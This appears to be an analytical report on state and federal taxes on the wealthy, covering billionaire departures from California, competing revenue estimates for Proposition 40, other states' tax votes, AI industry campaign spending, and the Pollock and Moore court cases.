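Larry Page did the most to leave California. On December 23 his family office, Koop, changed from a California company to a Delaware one, according to state filings reviewed by Fortune (2026). Three other organisations linked to him did the same that month. *Larry Page could dodge nearly $15 billion in taxes after leaving California* (Lake, 2026) reports that he also bought two Miami estates for $173.4 million. Based on his October fortune of $292 billion, the tax would have cost him nearly $15 billion.

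TechCentral.ie's *Google founders move business interests, avoiding California ‘billionaire tax’* (2026) reports that Page closed about 45 companies or moved them out of the state, and that a trust linked to him bought the cheaper of the two Miami houses. Sergey Brin closed about 15 companies or moved them to Nevada. He bought a $42 million home on the Nevada side of Lake Tahoe, and later a house in Miami.

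Peter Thiel was preparing to leave in the last week of December, according to *Peter Thiel and Larry Page are preparing to flee California* (Ma, 2025). Don Hankey, who made his fortune in car loans, and Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of Uber, reportedly moved because of the tax too. Mark Zuckerberg bought property in Florida but kept running Meta from Silicon Valley.

### What counts as leaving

Moving a company to Delaware could not by itself reduce the tax, because the measure covered a resident's wealth anywhere in the world. The filings mattered only as evidence of where the owner lived. To stop being a Californian for tax purposes, a person has to cut most personal and business ties to the state and move their daily life elsewhere. Boll and his co-authors think doing this in a few weeks was nearly impossible, and report that lawyers who handle such cases for rich clients doubt anyone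 managed it.

They think Page is the only one of the four richest who might persuade the state that he left in time, because he has spent most of his time in Florida since late December. Thiel, Hankey and Kalanick might also have left in time. Brin reportedly divides his time between Nevada and California and still works at Alphabet's offices, which very likely makes him a California resident.

Opponents counted differently. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, lists six public departures before the cutoff, including Page and Brin, and says they put $536 billion beyond the tax's reach. Its voter guide, *PROP 40*, adds that every disputed case would take the state time and money, whatever the outcome. But the guide also notes that departing billionaires who were certain of winning their residency disputes would not need to spend so much to defeat the measure. This undermines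 the guide's own count. Brin spent over $100 million, so he may well have doubted that he had escaped the tax.

### Two estimates of the revenue

Both teams of economists had taken sides. Saez had advised the campaign, and the California Budget & Policy Center says he helped write the measure. He and three law professors, including Galle and Gamage, also wrote the supporters' expert report, the source of the $100 billion figure. Joshua Rauh, a senior fellow at Hoover, argued publicly against the tax. In a debate with Saez at Stanford in March 2026, he said its supporters "would liquidate Silicon Valley for an extra $2 billion per year", according to the Hoover Institution.

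*The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act* (Jaros and Rauh, 2026) gives the opposing estimate. Net present value is the sum of all future gains and losses in today's money.

| | Boll and colleagues, July 2026 | Jaros and Rauh, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth tax collected | $104 billion | $30 billion (range $28–36 billion) |
| Share of the tax base that left in time | 5 percent | Nearly 30 percent |
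| Risk that courts strike the tax down | Not counted | Counted |
| Income tax that billionaires pay | $3.2 billion a year | $3.3–5.8 billion a year |
| How long the lost income tax stays lost | Temporarily | Permanently |
| Net effect on the state | Gain of about $100 billion | Loss of $38.9 billion |

Boll and his co-authors estimate the tax's revenue by taking 5 percent of the $2,307 billion that California's billionaires owned on July 1, 2026, and subtracting a tenth for avoidance of every kind. They attribute half of that avoidance to billionaires moving out of the state.

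Rauh's team explained its method step by step in Liberty Lens' *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, which covers an earlier version of the paper, from March. They began with the supporters' original base of $2.19 trillion, which would yield $109.5 billion before any avoidance. Removing real estate and three people who already lived elsewhere reduced this to $94.2 billion. Larry Ellison of Oracle, who left for Hawaii in 2020, accounted for $12.3 billion of the reduction. (Boll and his co-authors also leave him out, but by July the rise in AI shares had more than made up for his exclusion.) Removing the six people who had publicly left lowered Rauh's estimate to $67.5 billion, and an allowance for people who had left without telling anyone lowered it to about $40 billion.

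#### Who counts as gone

Page's and Brin's Alphabet shares were worth about $470 billion at the end of 2025, which is most of the $536 billion. Boll and his co-authors assume that only 5 percent of the tax base escaped the tax. That looks too low if Page avoided it, since he alone holds about 12 percent of the base. In their second scenario, Page, Thiel, Hankey and Kalanick all escape the tax, and revenue falls to $89 billion. If Brin escaped as well, revenue would be a little under $80 billion.

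The named departures therefore explain only about a third of the gap between $104 billion and $30 billion. In the March version, most of the rest came from people who left without announcing it. The drop from $67.5 billion to $40 billion means that another $550 billion of wealth had left, slightly more than the six announced departures combined, and nobody has said whose it was.

That figure rests on research into European wealth taxes. Economists measure the response with a semi-elasticity, the percentage of the tax base that leaves for each percentage point of annual tax. Studies of Spanish regions and Swiss cantons put it at about 8 to 10. Both teams use 10, but they disagree about the tax rate to multiply it by. Proposition 40 amounted to 1 percent a year for five years, which would suggest a loss of around 10 percent. Boll and his co-authors say Rauh's team treated it as though billionaires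 expected to pay 5 percent every year, which gives a loss of roughly half. Neither team can be very confident in its estimate, because the European studies also cover millionaires, who may behave differently from billionaires, and because moving between American states is easier than moving abroad.

The October version lowers its revenue estimate to account for the chance that courts would strike down the tax. If about $67 billion remained after the six departures, this discount and any other changes removed more than half of it to reach $30 billion. A state treasurer can reasonably plan that way. But only the $104 billion figure estimates what billionaires would pay if the law stood, and many people compared the two as if they measured the same thing.

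Boll and his co-authors also infer that 368 California billionaires are missing from the *Forbes* list, because it includes fewer Californians with between $1 billion and $4.5 billion than the usual shape of wealth distributions would predict. These people would add about $24 billion in revenue, but Boll and his co-authors sensibly leave them out of their main estimate.

#### How much income tax leaves with them

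When a billionaire moves away, California also loses that person's income tax. Both teams must estimate this amount because the state publishes tax statistics by income, not wealth. In the March version, Rauh's team assumed that the wealthiest Californians have 78.4 percent of the income of the top earners. Boll and his co-authors use 50 percent, based on a study that matched the *Forbes* list with federal tax returns. They estimate a total of $3.2 billion a year, or 2.4 percent of the state's income tax.

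How much income tax California loses depends on which billionaires leave. From 2019 to 2025, Larry Page paid an average of $76 million a year in state income tax on his Alphabet holdings, and Sergey Brin paid $52 million. Together they paid about 4 percent of the income tax collected from the state's billionaires, although they hold nearly a quarter of those billionaires' combined wealth.

Estimates that assume tax payments rise in proportion to wealth are therefore badly wrong for the largest fortunes. In *Wealth Tax Would Cost State More Than $3.5 Billion* (2026), the California Tax Foundation, CalTax's research foundation, put the recurring loss from nine departures at $2.77 billion a year. That is close to the total that Boll and his co-authors think California's 250 billionaires pay. They calculate that the foundation's assumptions overstate the income tax on Page's, Brin's and Zuckerberg's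 company shares by a factor of six.

Past payments could understate the loss because they leave out tax on future share sales. If Page sold most of his shares while living in California, the state's top rate of 13.3 percent would bring in around $30 billion. His departure removes that possibility, though he has shown little sign of selling.

#### How long the loss lasts

Treating the missing income tax as permanent does more than any other choice to turn a gain into a loss. If a state's yearly loss starts at *L* dollars and grows at rate *g* forever, the total in today's money is *L* ÷ (*r* − *g*), where *r* is the discount rate. Boll and his co-authors report that the earlier version of the rival paper used 1.5 percent for *r* − *g*, so each dollar of first-year loss adds about 67 dollars to the total.

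At that rate, if the state collects $30 billion and still ends up $38.9 billion worse off, it must be losing roughly $1 billion a year. If that loss lasted only five years, it would total about $5 billion, and the state would gain around $25 billion even using Jaros and Rauh's low revenue figure. If the loss lasted forever but the formula used 3 percent, the state would roughly break even.

In Boll and his co-authors' second scenario, Page and the three others escape the tax, and Brin, Zuckerberg and the DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang leave later. The state then loses $0.51 billion a year in income tax. At their opponents' discount rate, which multiplies the annual loss by 67, the total loss is $34 billion. That still leaves a gain of more than $50 billion, so their conclusion still holds, provided the courts uphold the tax and few people leave quietly.

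Boll and his co-authors argue that a one-time tax gives nobody a reason to stay away forever. Rauh's team replies that California would have charged it more than once. The measure would have permanently removed the constitution's 0.4 percent limit on taxing assets such as shares, and the state has a record of keeping temporary taxes. Voters approved temporary increases in income tax rates in 2012, extended them in 2016 and made them permanent in November 2026.

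This is a good reason to doubt the promise of a single payment, and Boll and his co-authors accept that success would have made further wealth taxes more likely. But an estimate that counts the people who leave because they expect more wealth taxes should also count what the remaining billionaires would pay in those taxes, and the $38.9 billion loss includes only one payment. Using the same semi-elasticity of 10, Boll and his co-authors find that a permanent 1 percent tax would lose 12 percent of its potential revenue to departures, including the lost income tax.

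The state's Legislative Analyst estimated that the tax would raise "tens of billions" of dollars, which could mean $30 billion or $89 billion. The Analyst also said the state might have ongoing income tax losses of less than $1 billion a year. That upper limit is close to the annual loss implied by Jaros and Rauh's result, so their estimate is not extreme. The Analyst did not say how long the losses would last, and whether the tax raises or loses money overall depends heavily on that.

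### Why four men matter so much

On July 1, 2026, Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang held $948 billion, or 41 percent of all the wealth of California's billionaires. The other 246 averaged about $5.5 billion each. Page's departure would reduce revenue from the wealth tax as much as the departure of about fifty of the others.

Concentration on this scale makes the relocation threat much stronger. A government can predict fairly well how thousands of taxpayers will respond to a new tax, because their individual decisions average out, but it cannot predict what Larry Page will do, and his choice alone changes the revenue by about $13 billion. The four also don't need to coordinate with anyone to make a credible threat to leave.

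The richest founders can do great damage to a wealth tax by leaving California, but fairly little to the state's existing budget. The four paid only about 9 percent of the income tax that billionaires paid between 2019 and 2025. Corporate tax depends on a company's sales in the state, so Alphabet would owe the same if Page lived in Miami.

Neither team's main estimate includes indirect effects. Croucher argues that billionaires matter less for the tax they pay than for the boom they represent, and notes the state's warning that a long fall in share prices could leave revenue up to $20 billion below forecast. If founders also moved their companies out of California, the damage could be far larger than any figure in the table. There is little sign of this so far. California companies received 60 percent of the money invested in American startups in 2025 and 82 percent in the first half of 2026,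 when the tax was already heading for the ballot. Most of that increase came from a few AI companies, above all Anthropic and OpenAI, so the figures are better evidence about AI than about how founders in general reacted to the tax. Investors may also have expected the tax to fail.

### Departure as a campaign argument

Opponents were citing the departures against the tax before the measure had qualified. In February, Winegarden (2026) wrote in *The Taxing Wealth Tax* that the tax had already driven away wealth and was damaging the economy. The Patriotic Millionaires, a group of rich people who want higher taxes on the rich, called tax migration a myth, but that claim is hard to defend in the case of a man who moved his family office nine days before the deadline.

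Much of the public argument confused people who had really left California by January 1 with people who left later. The first group owed nothing however the vote went, while the second would have owed the tax if it passed, unless a court rejected the date. So a no vote could not save the revenue from this tax. It could only reassure people who feared the next one and perhaps persuade some who had left to return.

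Newsom's warning about driving taxpayers away makes sense on those terms. The claim that 30 percent of the tax base had already left is a reason to expect the tax to raise less revenue, but a weaker reason to think rejecting it would help.

### After the tax failed

None of the best-known billionaires who left California seems to have announced a return by early December 2026. *California faces one-two punch as voters reject wealth tax* (Macias, 2026) reported that warnings of an exodus continued after the vote. Two days after the election, *California's wealth tax fails* (Zitelmann, 2026) argued that the damage would remain because the state had lost the future income tax of the rich people who left.

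Whether the billionaires who left come back will test the two teams' assumptions. Boll and his co-authors expect the effect of departures to fade if no wealth tax follows, either because people return or because new fortunes replace the old ones. Proposition 42 should help, although voters could reverse it if the union tries again in 2028. But Florida and Nevada have no income tax, which gives people who have already moved there a reason to stay. A month is too short to tell who will return. If Page stays in Florida, California will lose about $76 million a year in income tax, with no wealth tax revenue to offset it.

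## Votes that wealthy opponents and AI companies lost

Washington State is home to Microsoft and Amazon, and until 2026 it had no personal income tax. The top 1 percent of earners there pay 4.1 percent of their income in state and local taxes, while the poorest fifth pay 13.8 percent, according to Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy figures cited by Fortune (2026). Yet since 2021 the state has created two taxes on its richest residents, and both have survived a repeal vote, which suggests that large fortunes do not reliably block taxes.

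### The capital gains tax that Bezos avoided and voters kept

In 2021 Washington's legislature passed a 7 percent tax on profits above $250,000 from selling shares, bonds and other investments. The tax exempted real estate and retirement accounts. A county court struck it down in March 2022 as an unconstitutional income tax. A year later, in *Quinn v. Washington*, the state supreme court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two because it considered the tax a charge on the sale rather than on the asset or the gain.

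The tax was unpopular at first. In November 2021 voters opposed it in a non-binding ballot question. Neither side reported any contributions, according to Ballotpedia's *Contributions to Washington ballot measure campaigns*. A December 2023 poll found 57 percent in favour of repeal and 29 percent against.

Brian Heywood, a hedge fund manager, got a repeal of Washington's capital gains tax onto the 2024 ballot. Ballotpedia's *Washington Initiative 2109, Repeal Capital Gains Tax Initiative (2024)* reports that committees supporting the repeal raised $17.4 million, including $6.4 million from Heywood, and those opposing it raised $9.7 million. Most of this money also paid for fights over other initiatives, so the ratio for the tax alone is unknown. Voters rejected the repeal, 64 percent to 36.

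In a May 2024 poll, voters favoured repeal by 47 percent to 36, but in a September poll they opposed it by 52 to 30. Campaigning may explain some of the change, but so may the wording of the question. The September poll used the official ballot language, including a statement that repeal would "decrease funding" for schools and childcare. The May poll left this statement out. A 2022 state law requires such a statement on measures that would change state revenue, as OPB's *Voters will see statement on Washington income tax measure’s budget effects* (2026) explains. The legislature's power over the ballot may therefore have affected the result more than the millions Heywood spent.

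Heywood was also a much weaker opponent than Sergey Brin. The Northwest Progressive Institute (2023), which campaigns against his initiatives, estimated his fortune at between $10 million and $25 million. His donations suggest that estimate is low, but he is far less wealthy than the founders of Amazon or Microsoft, none of whom appears among the repeal's largest donors. Nick Hanauer, a rich venture capitalist, was one of the main donors on the other side, giving $500,000 to keep the tax.

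Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, no longer needed the repeal to pass once he left Washington, whatever his main reason for moving. In November 2023 he announced a move from Seattle to Miami, saying he wanted to be near his parents and his space company's work in Florida. The following February he sold about $8.5 billion of Amazon shares. He would have owed nearly $600 million in tax on that sale if he had still lived in Washington.

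The state's richest taxpayer could escape the tax without a political fight, but it still raised a lot of money without him. In 2023 fewer than 4,000 people paid it, and they paid either $786 million, according to The Daily Herald's *Washington’s capital gains tax survives repeal effort*, or $890 million, according to Ballotpedia.

### The income tax that voters kept

In March 2026 Washington's legislature passed a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million. The final senate vote was 27 to 21, according to Bloomberg Government's *Washington Millionaires Tax Heads to Governor in First for State* (2026). The tax applies to income from 2028 onward, and the first payments are due in 2029. State officials expect it to raise $3.1 billion in its first fiscal year, according to OPB's *Washington revenue officials* (2026).

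This was politically risky because Washington voters had rejected seven of eight earlier measures on personal income taxes, and the state supreme court had struck down the only one they approved, in 1932. In 2024 the legislature enacted an initiative from Heywood's group, Let's Go Washington, that banned such taxes. Two years later it amended the ban to allow the new one, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington voters decided on eight ballot measures related to personal income taxes*. California's billionaires put their ban in the constitution, so the legislature could not amend it the same way.

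Heywood tried to repeal this tax too. The state supreme court ruled that the tax was exempt from a referendum because it raised revenue for the state (Bloomberg Government, *Washington State Millionaires’ Tax Spared From Voter Referendum*, 2026), so he had to use a citizens' initiative, a harder route to the ballot. His Initiative 645 would also have prohibited every state and local tax on individual income (Dailyfly, *Washington initiative launched to repeal high-earner income tax law*).

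This time the tax's supporters raised more than three times as much as the campaign for repeal, mostly from labour unions, according to OPB's *Washington voters likely to keep ‘millionaires tax’ after election night returns* (2026). On election night 58.1 percent of the votes counted were for keeping the tax, and the repeal failed.

Supporters had done much to overcome the free-rider problem. The revenue will pay for free meals for all schoolchildren, a tax break for small businesses and a tax credit for more than 460,000 additional people, according to *WA initiatives saw mixed results, while progress prevailed nationwide* (Young-Flynn, 2026). Each of these groups had something specific to lose from repeal. Governor Bob Ferguson also campaigned for the tax, according to *Ferguson Campaigns Against Initiative to Repeal Washington ‘Millionaires Tax’* (Brunner, 2026).

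Heywood argued that "this income tax is coming for all of us", according to OPB's *Washington state’s ‘millionaires tax’ wins former Gov. Jay Inslee’s endorsement* (2026). The worry was fair, because the legislature had abandoned its own ban within two years. A similar warning to Californians about their savings had far more money behind it.

Washington's politicians have been more cautious about taxing assets. In April 2025 Ferguson refused to sign a budget that relied on a proposed tax on very large holdings of shares and bonds. Legislators created the income tax in their 2026 session, but in the same session they reversed recent increases in the state's estate tax. *Winners, losers and takeaways from WA's legislative session* (2026) interprets the reversal as a tacit admission that they had gone too far. The income tax still faces a lawsuit, and court precedents are against it.

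### Colorado, California and Massachusetts

Colorado's Amendment 87 is better evidence against the circularity problem, because its supporters had no more money than their opponents and lacked the backing of the state's leading Democrats. The amendment replaces a flat 4.4 percent income tax with six rates, ranging from 3.7 percent to 8.4 percent, the rate on income above $1 million. According to *5 states vote for major changes to income tax* (Marsden, 2026), people with taxable income below about $511,000 should pay less than before. *Colorado's blue wave delivers historic income tax overhaul* (Alvarez, 2026) reported that the amendment passed with 51.4 percent of the vote in preliminary results, although the Democratic governor, Jared Polis, and the governor-elect, Phil Weiser, opposed it.

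Supporters had spent a little less than $2 million by mid-October, according to *Millions in 'Dark Money' Spent to Influence Colorado Voters* (Woodruff, 2026). One opposing committee had spent about the same, a group linked to the industrialist Charles Koch had spent $350,000, and a third committee had received $2.6 million for this and seven other measures. If all $2.6 million is counted, opponents had about two and a half times what supporters had spent. Much of the opponents' money came from groups that do not name their donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much billionaires gave.

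Opponents in Colorado also tried methods used in California. Voters rejected their rival ballot measure, which would have capped income tax at 4.4 percent. A lawsuit over how supporters had gathered signatures failed in the state supreme court days before the election (Daley, 2026, *Amendment 87 stays on the ballot after Colorado Supreme Court decision*).

California's own income tax vote was easier for supporters to win because voters could judge the higher rates by fourteen years of experience. Proposition 3 made permanent the rates in force since 2012, which would otherwise have expired in 2031. They apply to the top 2 percent of earners, starting at about $371,000 for a single person. Jacobin's *A History of Taxing the Rich in California* (2026), a supporter's account, reports that the measure won by more than 60 percent to 40. The taxes brought in over $14 billion last year, so by revenue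 Proposition 3 was a bigger victory for supporters of taxing the rich than either Washington's or Colorado's.

In November 2022, Massachusetts voters approved a 4 percent surtax on income above $1 million, by about 52 percent to 48. Teachers' unions paid for much of the campaign in favor, which spent about $30 million, roughly twice as much as its opponents. The state initially budgeted for $1 billion in revenue from the surtax, but it raised about $2.5 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2024 and about $3 billion the year after.

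Those sums rule out a departure of taxpayers large enough to cancel the revenue. Some taxpayers may still have left, and a strong stock market, which raises top incomes, could have hidden the loss. The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, reported in 2025 that the number of Massachusetts residents worth at least $1 million had grown by 39 percent in two years. This is weak evidence about migration, because many people become millionaires when house and share prices rise, and most people worth $1 million earn far too little to owe the surtax.

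### Illinois, where two billionaires paid for the campaigns

Illinois voters rejected a graduated income tax in November 2020 by about 53 percent to 47. Governor J. B. Pritzker, an heir to the Hyatt hotel fortune, gave more than $56 million of his own money to the campaign for the tax. Ken Griffin, a hedge fund manager who then lived in Chicago, gave nearly $54 million to the opposition.

The proposal would have replaced a flat rate of 4.95 percent with rates of up to 7.99 percent, and only about 3 percent of taxpayers would have paid more. ProPublica, using leaked federal tax records, later put Griffin's average income between 2013 and 2018 at about $1.7 billion a year. At that income, the increase would have cost him about $52 million a year, so by defeating the tax he could expect to recover his donation in little more than a year.

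A billionaire funded each side in Illinois, which makes it hard to argue that money alone decides these votes. The result also shows that a tax on income can lose. Opponents warned that the legislature would use its new power to raise taxes on the middle class and on pensions. They had a reasonable basis for this warning, because the amendment removed the constitution's requirement of a single rate without specifying who should pay more.

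Four years later, Illinois voters considered a narrower proposal, an extra 3 percent tax on income above $1 million to fund property tax relief. About 60 percent supported it. The vote was non-binding, so wealthy opponents had little reason to fight it, but the result suggests that the 2020 amendment failed partly because of its design or the campaign against it, not only because voters disliked taxing high incomes.

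### Why the income taxes won

| Vote | What the tax applies to | Who pays | Campaign money | Political leaders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2020 | Income, with higher rates above $250,000 | About 3% of taxpayers | About equal | Governor in favour | Tax rejected, 53–47 |
| Massachusetts, 2022 | Income above $1 million | Roughly 20,000 households | Supporters ahead, 2 to 1 | Democratic legislators in favour, Republican governor against | Tax passed, 52–48 |
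| Washington, 2024 | Realised gains above $250,000 | Fewer than 4,000 people | Opponents ahead, 1.8 to 1 (shared with other measures) | Democrats in favour, Republicans against | Tax kept, 64–36 |
| Washington, 2026 | Income above $1 million | 21,000 to 30,000 filers | Supporters ahead, over 3 to 1 | Governor in favour | Tax kept, about 58–42 |
| Colorado, 2026 | Income, with increases above about $511,000 | Filers above that level | Opponents ahead, up to 2.5 to 1 | Governor and governor-elect against | Tax passed, 51–49 |
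| California Proposition 3, 2026 | Income above about $371,000 | Top 2% of earners | Low-profile campaign | Unions led the campaign | Tax extended, over 60–40 |
| California Proposition 40, 2026 | Net worth above $1 billion | About 250 people | Opponents ahead, 5 to 1, or over 10 to 1 with the countermeasures | Governor against | Tax rejected, 52.8–47.2 |

All five successful taxes in the table apply to income or realised gains. Voters already know how an income tax works, and nobody has to value a private company to collect one. ABC News also cites the difference between taxing income and taxing assets to explain why California's billionaire tax failed in a good year for taxes on the rich. The legislatures of Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island also approved new taxes on incomes above $1 million in 2026. But income tax proposals can still lose, as in Illinois, and one large vote on a wealth tax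 is too little evidence to conclude that a tax on assets will lose.

The amounts at stake differed much more than the results did. Washington's income tax should cost the average payer between $100,000 and $150,000 a year, if the state's forecast and the two estimates of the number of payers are right. Proposition 40 would have cost the average California billionaire about $400 million. A typical payer in Washington would not have gained by financing a statewide campaign, even one certain to succeed.

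Founders have especially little to lose from income taxes. Larry Page paid California an average of $76 million a year. About $17 million of that came from the rates that Proposition 3 extended, which account for up to three percentage points of the top rate of 13.3 percent. His bill under Proposition 40 would have been more than 800 times that $17 million. Griffin had more to lose because he made his money in a hedge fund, whose profits are taxable income every year. He fought an income tax as hard as Brin later fought a wealth tax.

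Smaller stakes and lower spending are therefore not separate explanations, since smaller stakes largely cause the lower spending. It is uncertain how much spending affects the result. The ratio between the two sides' spending is a poor guide. Taxes won in Colorado and in Washington in 2024 although their opponents had more money, and a tax lost in Illinois when spending was about equal.

Opponents' spending per resident fits the results better. The taxes lost in California and Illinois, the two states where opponents spent the most per resident. Opponents spent between $4 and $10 per resident in California, depending on whether spending on the countermeasures is included, and Griffin alone spent over $4 in Illinois. Opponents spent about $2 in Massachusetts and in Washington's 2024 vote, and less than $1 in Colorado.

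This is suggestive, but five votes cannot settle the matter, and a tax with real weaknesses may attract money that then appears to have defeated it. The political climate also differed from vote to vote, although that hardly helps to explain Proposition 40, which lost on the same day that Democrats won large victories across the country. (More conservative states moved in the opposite direction that day: North Carolina and Iowa made it harder to raise income taxes in future.)

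These votes refute the strong version of the circularity problem, because they show that rich people can lose a tax fight even when they outspend the other side and have the governor's support. They provide much less evidence against the weaker version, which is that very large fortunes make such taxes less likely. Apart from Griffin, few of the richest people affected seem to have fought hard, and the taxes that passed would barely slow the growth of a founder's fortune. A tax heavy enough to reduce a billionaire's political power would be closer in stakes to Proposition 40 than to Washington's income tax.

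### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mostly to influence who would regulate them. The best-known committee, Leading the Future, supported candidates who favoured light national rules over separate state laws. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and had raised about $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta set aside about $65 million for its own committees, which concentrated on state elections.

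AI companies and their employees supported different sides. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safety rules. At OpenAI, Brockman opposed Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York who defended states' right to pass AI safety laws. But the company's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups that supported him, according to *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026).

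Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in November and the groups that favoured safety rules did well. It also judged that AI did not seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. So the results are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking the industry's money. With such a large swing to one party, many well-funded candidates would have lost regardless of who paid for their advertising.

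A billionaire who cannot get a candidate elected may still be able to defeat a tax. Candidate races involve dozens of issues, and voters often decide by party. Ballot measures carry no party label, and opponents only have to make voters doubtful enough to vote no. Defeating a tax in a legislature can be even easier. California's legislature needs a two-thirds vote to raise taxes, so opponents could lose most of the races they paid for and still have enough allies to block a tax increase.

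Losing a candidate race is also less final than losing a vote on a wealth tax. The industry can lobby the winner the following month or support her at the next election, and it may still get much of what it wanted, whereas someone who loses a tax vote owes the tax. A donor who would spend $25 million to influence AI regulation might reasonably spend ten times as much to avoid a tax of several billion dollars, so midterm spending is a poor guide to what AI founders would spend against a tax on themselves.

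### The data centre votes

Technology companies did even worse in local votes on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI systems. CNBC counted 41 ballot measures in ten states that would restrict data centre construction, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

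Olson's logic favours the residents in these disputes. People who live near a proposed site expect higher electricity bills, heavy water use and polluted air, so they have strong personal reasons to organise. The company can usually build somewhere else, which limits how much it loses if one town votes no. Threatening to leave also doesn't work on people who want the company to go. A wealth tax reverses these conditions, because the owners have the most at stake individually and the state wants them to stay.

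The data centre votes show that many people distrust the industry, and supporters of a tax on AI fortunes could use that distrust. Opponents of the tax would have good reason to keep AI companies out of their advertising, much as the campaign for Proposition 42 kept billionaires out of its own.

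## How courts have blocked taxes on wealth in the United States

A court can strike down a popular tax even after it has passed a legislature and survived a repeal vote. The Supreme Court struck down the federal income tax in 1895, and part of that ruling is still the main legal obstacle to a federal wealth tax.

### The income tax case of 1895

In August 1894 Congress cut tariffs, which had fallen heavily on working people, and replaced some of the lost revenue with a 2 percent tax on incomes above $4,000. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Pollock v. Farmers’ Loan and Trust Company (1895)* puts that threshold at $103,000 in modern dollars. Corporations also owed 2 percent. Banks, insurers and trust companies were especially angry because the law exempted customer-owned financial institutions.

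Opponents faced two obstacles in court. The Supreme Court had upheld the Civil War income tax in 1881, and a federal statute barred lawsuits to stop the collection of a tax. Hansen (2016), in *The 1894 Act to reduce taxation*, explains how William Guthrie, a New York corporate lawyer, got around the statute. Charles Pollock of Boston owned ten shares in the Farmers' Loan and Trust Company. By arrangement with Guthrie, the company's board announced that it would pay the tax without protest. Guthrie then sued the company on Pollock's behalf for wasting its shareholders' money on an unconstitutional tax. The statute did not apply because the suit was formally between a shareholder and his company, but the court would have to rule on the tax to decide the case.

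Newspapers guessed that rich New Yorkers were paying for the case. According to Hansen, the newspapers were largely right, because Guthrie's corporate clients paid and the lawyers on both sides were essentially working for the trust companies.

The case depended on the apportionment rule, which requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. The Constitution does not define a direct tax. Cutler (2023), in *Hamilton vs. Jefferson in Supreme Court Direct Tax Jurisprudence*, traces the rule to the bargain over slavery at the 1787 convention, which counted three-fifths of enslaved people towards both a state's seats in Congress and its share of direct taxes. When one delegate asked what direct taxation meant, James Madison noted that "No one answered." In *Hylton v. United States* (1796), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on carriages that Congress had not apportioned.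 The justices suggested that only taxes on land and taxes of a fixed sum per person were direct, and that was effectively the law for a century.

When the Court first heard *Pollock*, one justice was ill. The Court struck down the tax on rents and on interest from city bonds but split four to four on the remaining questions. On May 20, 1895, the full Court struck down the whole income tax by five votes to four. It held that taxes on personal property, which includes shares and bonds, and taxes on the income from that property were both direct taxes. In dissent, Justice Henry Brown called the decision a "surrender of the taxing power to the moneyed class".

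The sick justice, Howell Jackson, had returned and voted for the tax, so one of its earlier supporters seems to have changed his mind. Historians have never agreed on who it was, as Hudspeth recounts in *The Case of the “Vacillating Jurist”*, and it is possible that no one switched. Hudspeth also cites a biography of the chief justice, which found that all five justices in the majority came from states with more wealth per person than any of the four dissenters' states. Party explains much less, since the majority included two Democrats and three Republicans and the dissenters were two of each. The trust companies' money got the question to the Court within months, but regional interests and the justices' own views of property more plausibly explain their votes.

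### Why apportionment makes a wealth tax unworkable

If Congress wanted to raise $20 billion from the billionaires of two states with 10 million people each, each state would have to supply $10 billion because their populations are equal. Billionaires with a combined $1 trillion in the first state would pay 1 percent, while those with a combined $50 billion in the second would pay 20 percent. The rate in any state equals the tax per resident divided by the taxable wealth per resident, so states with less taxable wealth per resident have higher rates.

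A federal tax apportioned by population and meant to raise $100 billion from billionaires would come to about $294 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. California, with about 39 million people, would owe $11.5 billion, or 0.5 percent of its billionaires' $2.3 trillion. A state with a million people and one billionaire worth $1.5 billion would have to take almost 20 percent of his fortune. A state with no billionaires would owe its share and have nobody to collect it from. This is backwards for a tax meant to limit the power of the largest fortunes, because the states where those fortunes are concentrated would have the lowest rates.

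Justice Samuel Chase gave a similar example in *Hylton*, in which a carriage owner would pay $8 in one state and $80 in another. He concluded that the framers could not have meant the rule to cover such taxes. In 1895 Attorney General Richard Olney told the Court that the inequalities would be "so gross and flagrant" that no government could use such a tax, according to the official report of *Pollock v. Farmers’ Loan and Trust Company*. The majority answered that the rule protected the states, which had given up other sources of revenue and were left with direct taxation as their main one. In practice, a court therefore bans a wealth tax by classifying it as direct.

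### The amendment that reversed the result for income

Congress proposed the Sixteenth Amendment in 1909, and enough states had ratified it by February 1913, eighteen years after *Pollock*. It lets Congress tax "incomes, from whatever source derived" without apportionment. Many people had expected it to fail, because an amendment needs two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The first rates ran from 1 to 7 percent, and by 1945 the top rate was 94 percent. The opponents of 1894 had escaped a 2 percent tax for eighteen years, but they had not stopped progressive taxation. (One part of their victory lasted longer. The Court did not formally abandon its ban on taxing interest from state and city bonds until 1988.)

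The Sixteenth Amendment applies only to taxes on incomes. *Pollock* had also called a tax on personal property itself direct, and no amendment has changed that. In its 2012 ruling on President Obama's health care law, the Court remarked that it had continued to treat such taxes as direct. Supporters of a federal wealth tax must either persuade the justices to abandon this position or win another amendment, which any thirteen states could block.

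### Moore v. United States

The most important recent case concerned a $14,729 tax bill. Charles and Kathleen Moore of Washington State had invested $40,000 in an Indian company that supplies farm tools and owned 13 percent of its common shares, according to Fortune (2023). The company reinvested its profits and paid no dividends. In 2017 a Republican Congress imposed a one-time tax on Americans who owned shares in such foreign companies, based on their portion of the profits the companies had kept. The Moores paid the tax and sued for a refund, arguing that they had received no income.

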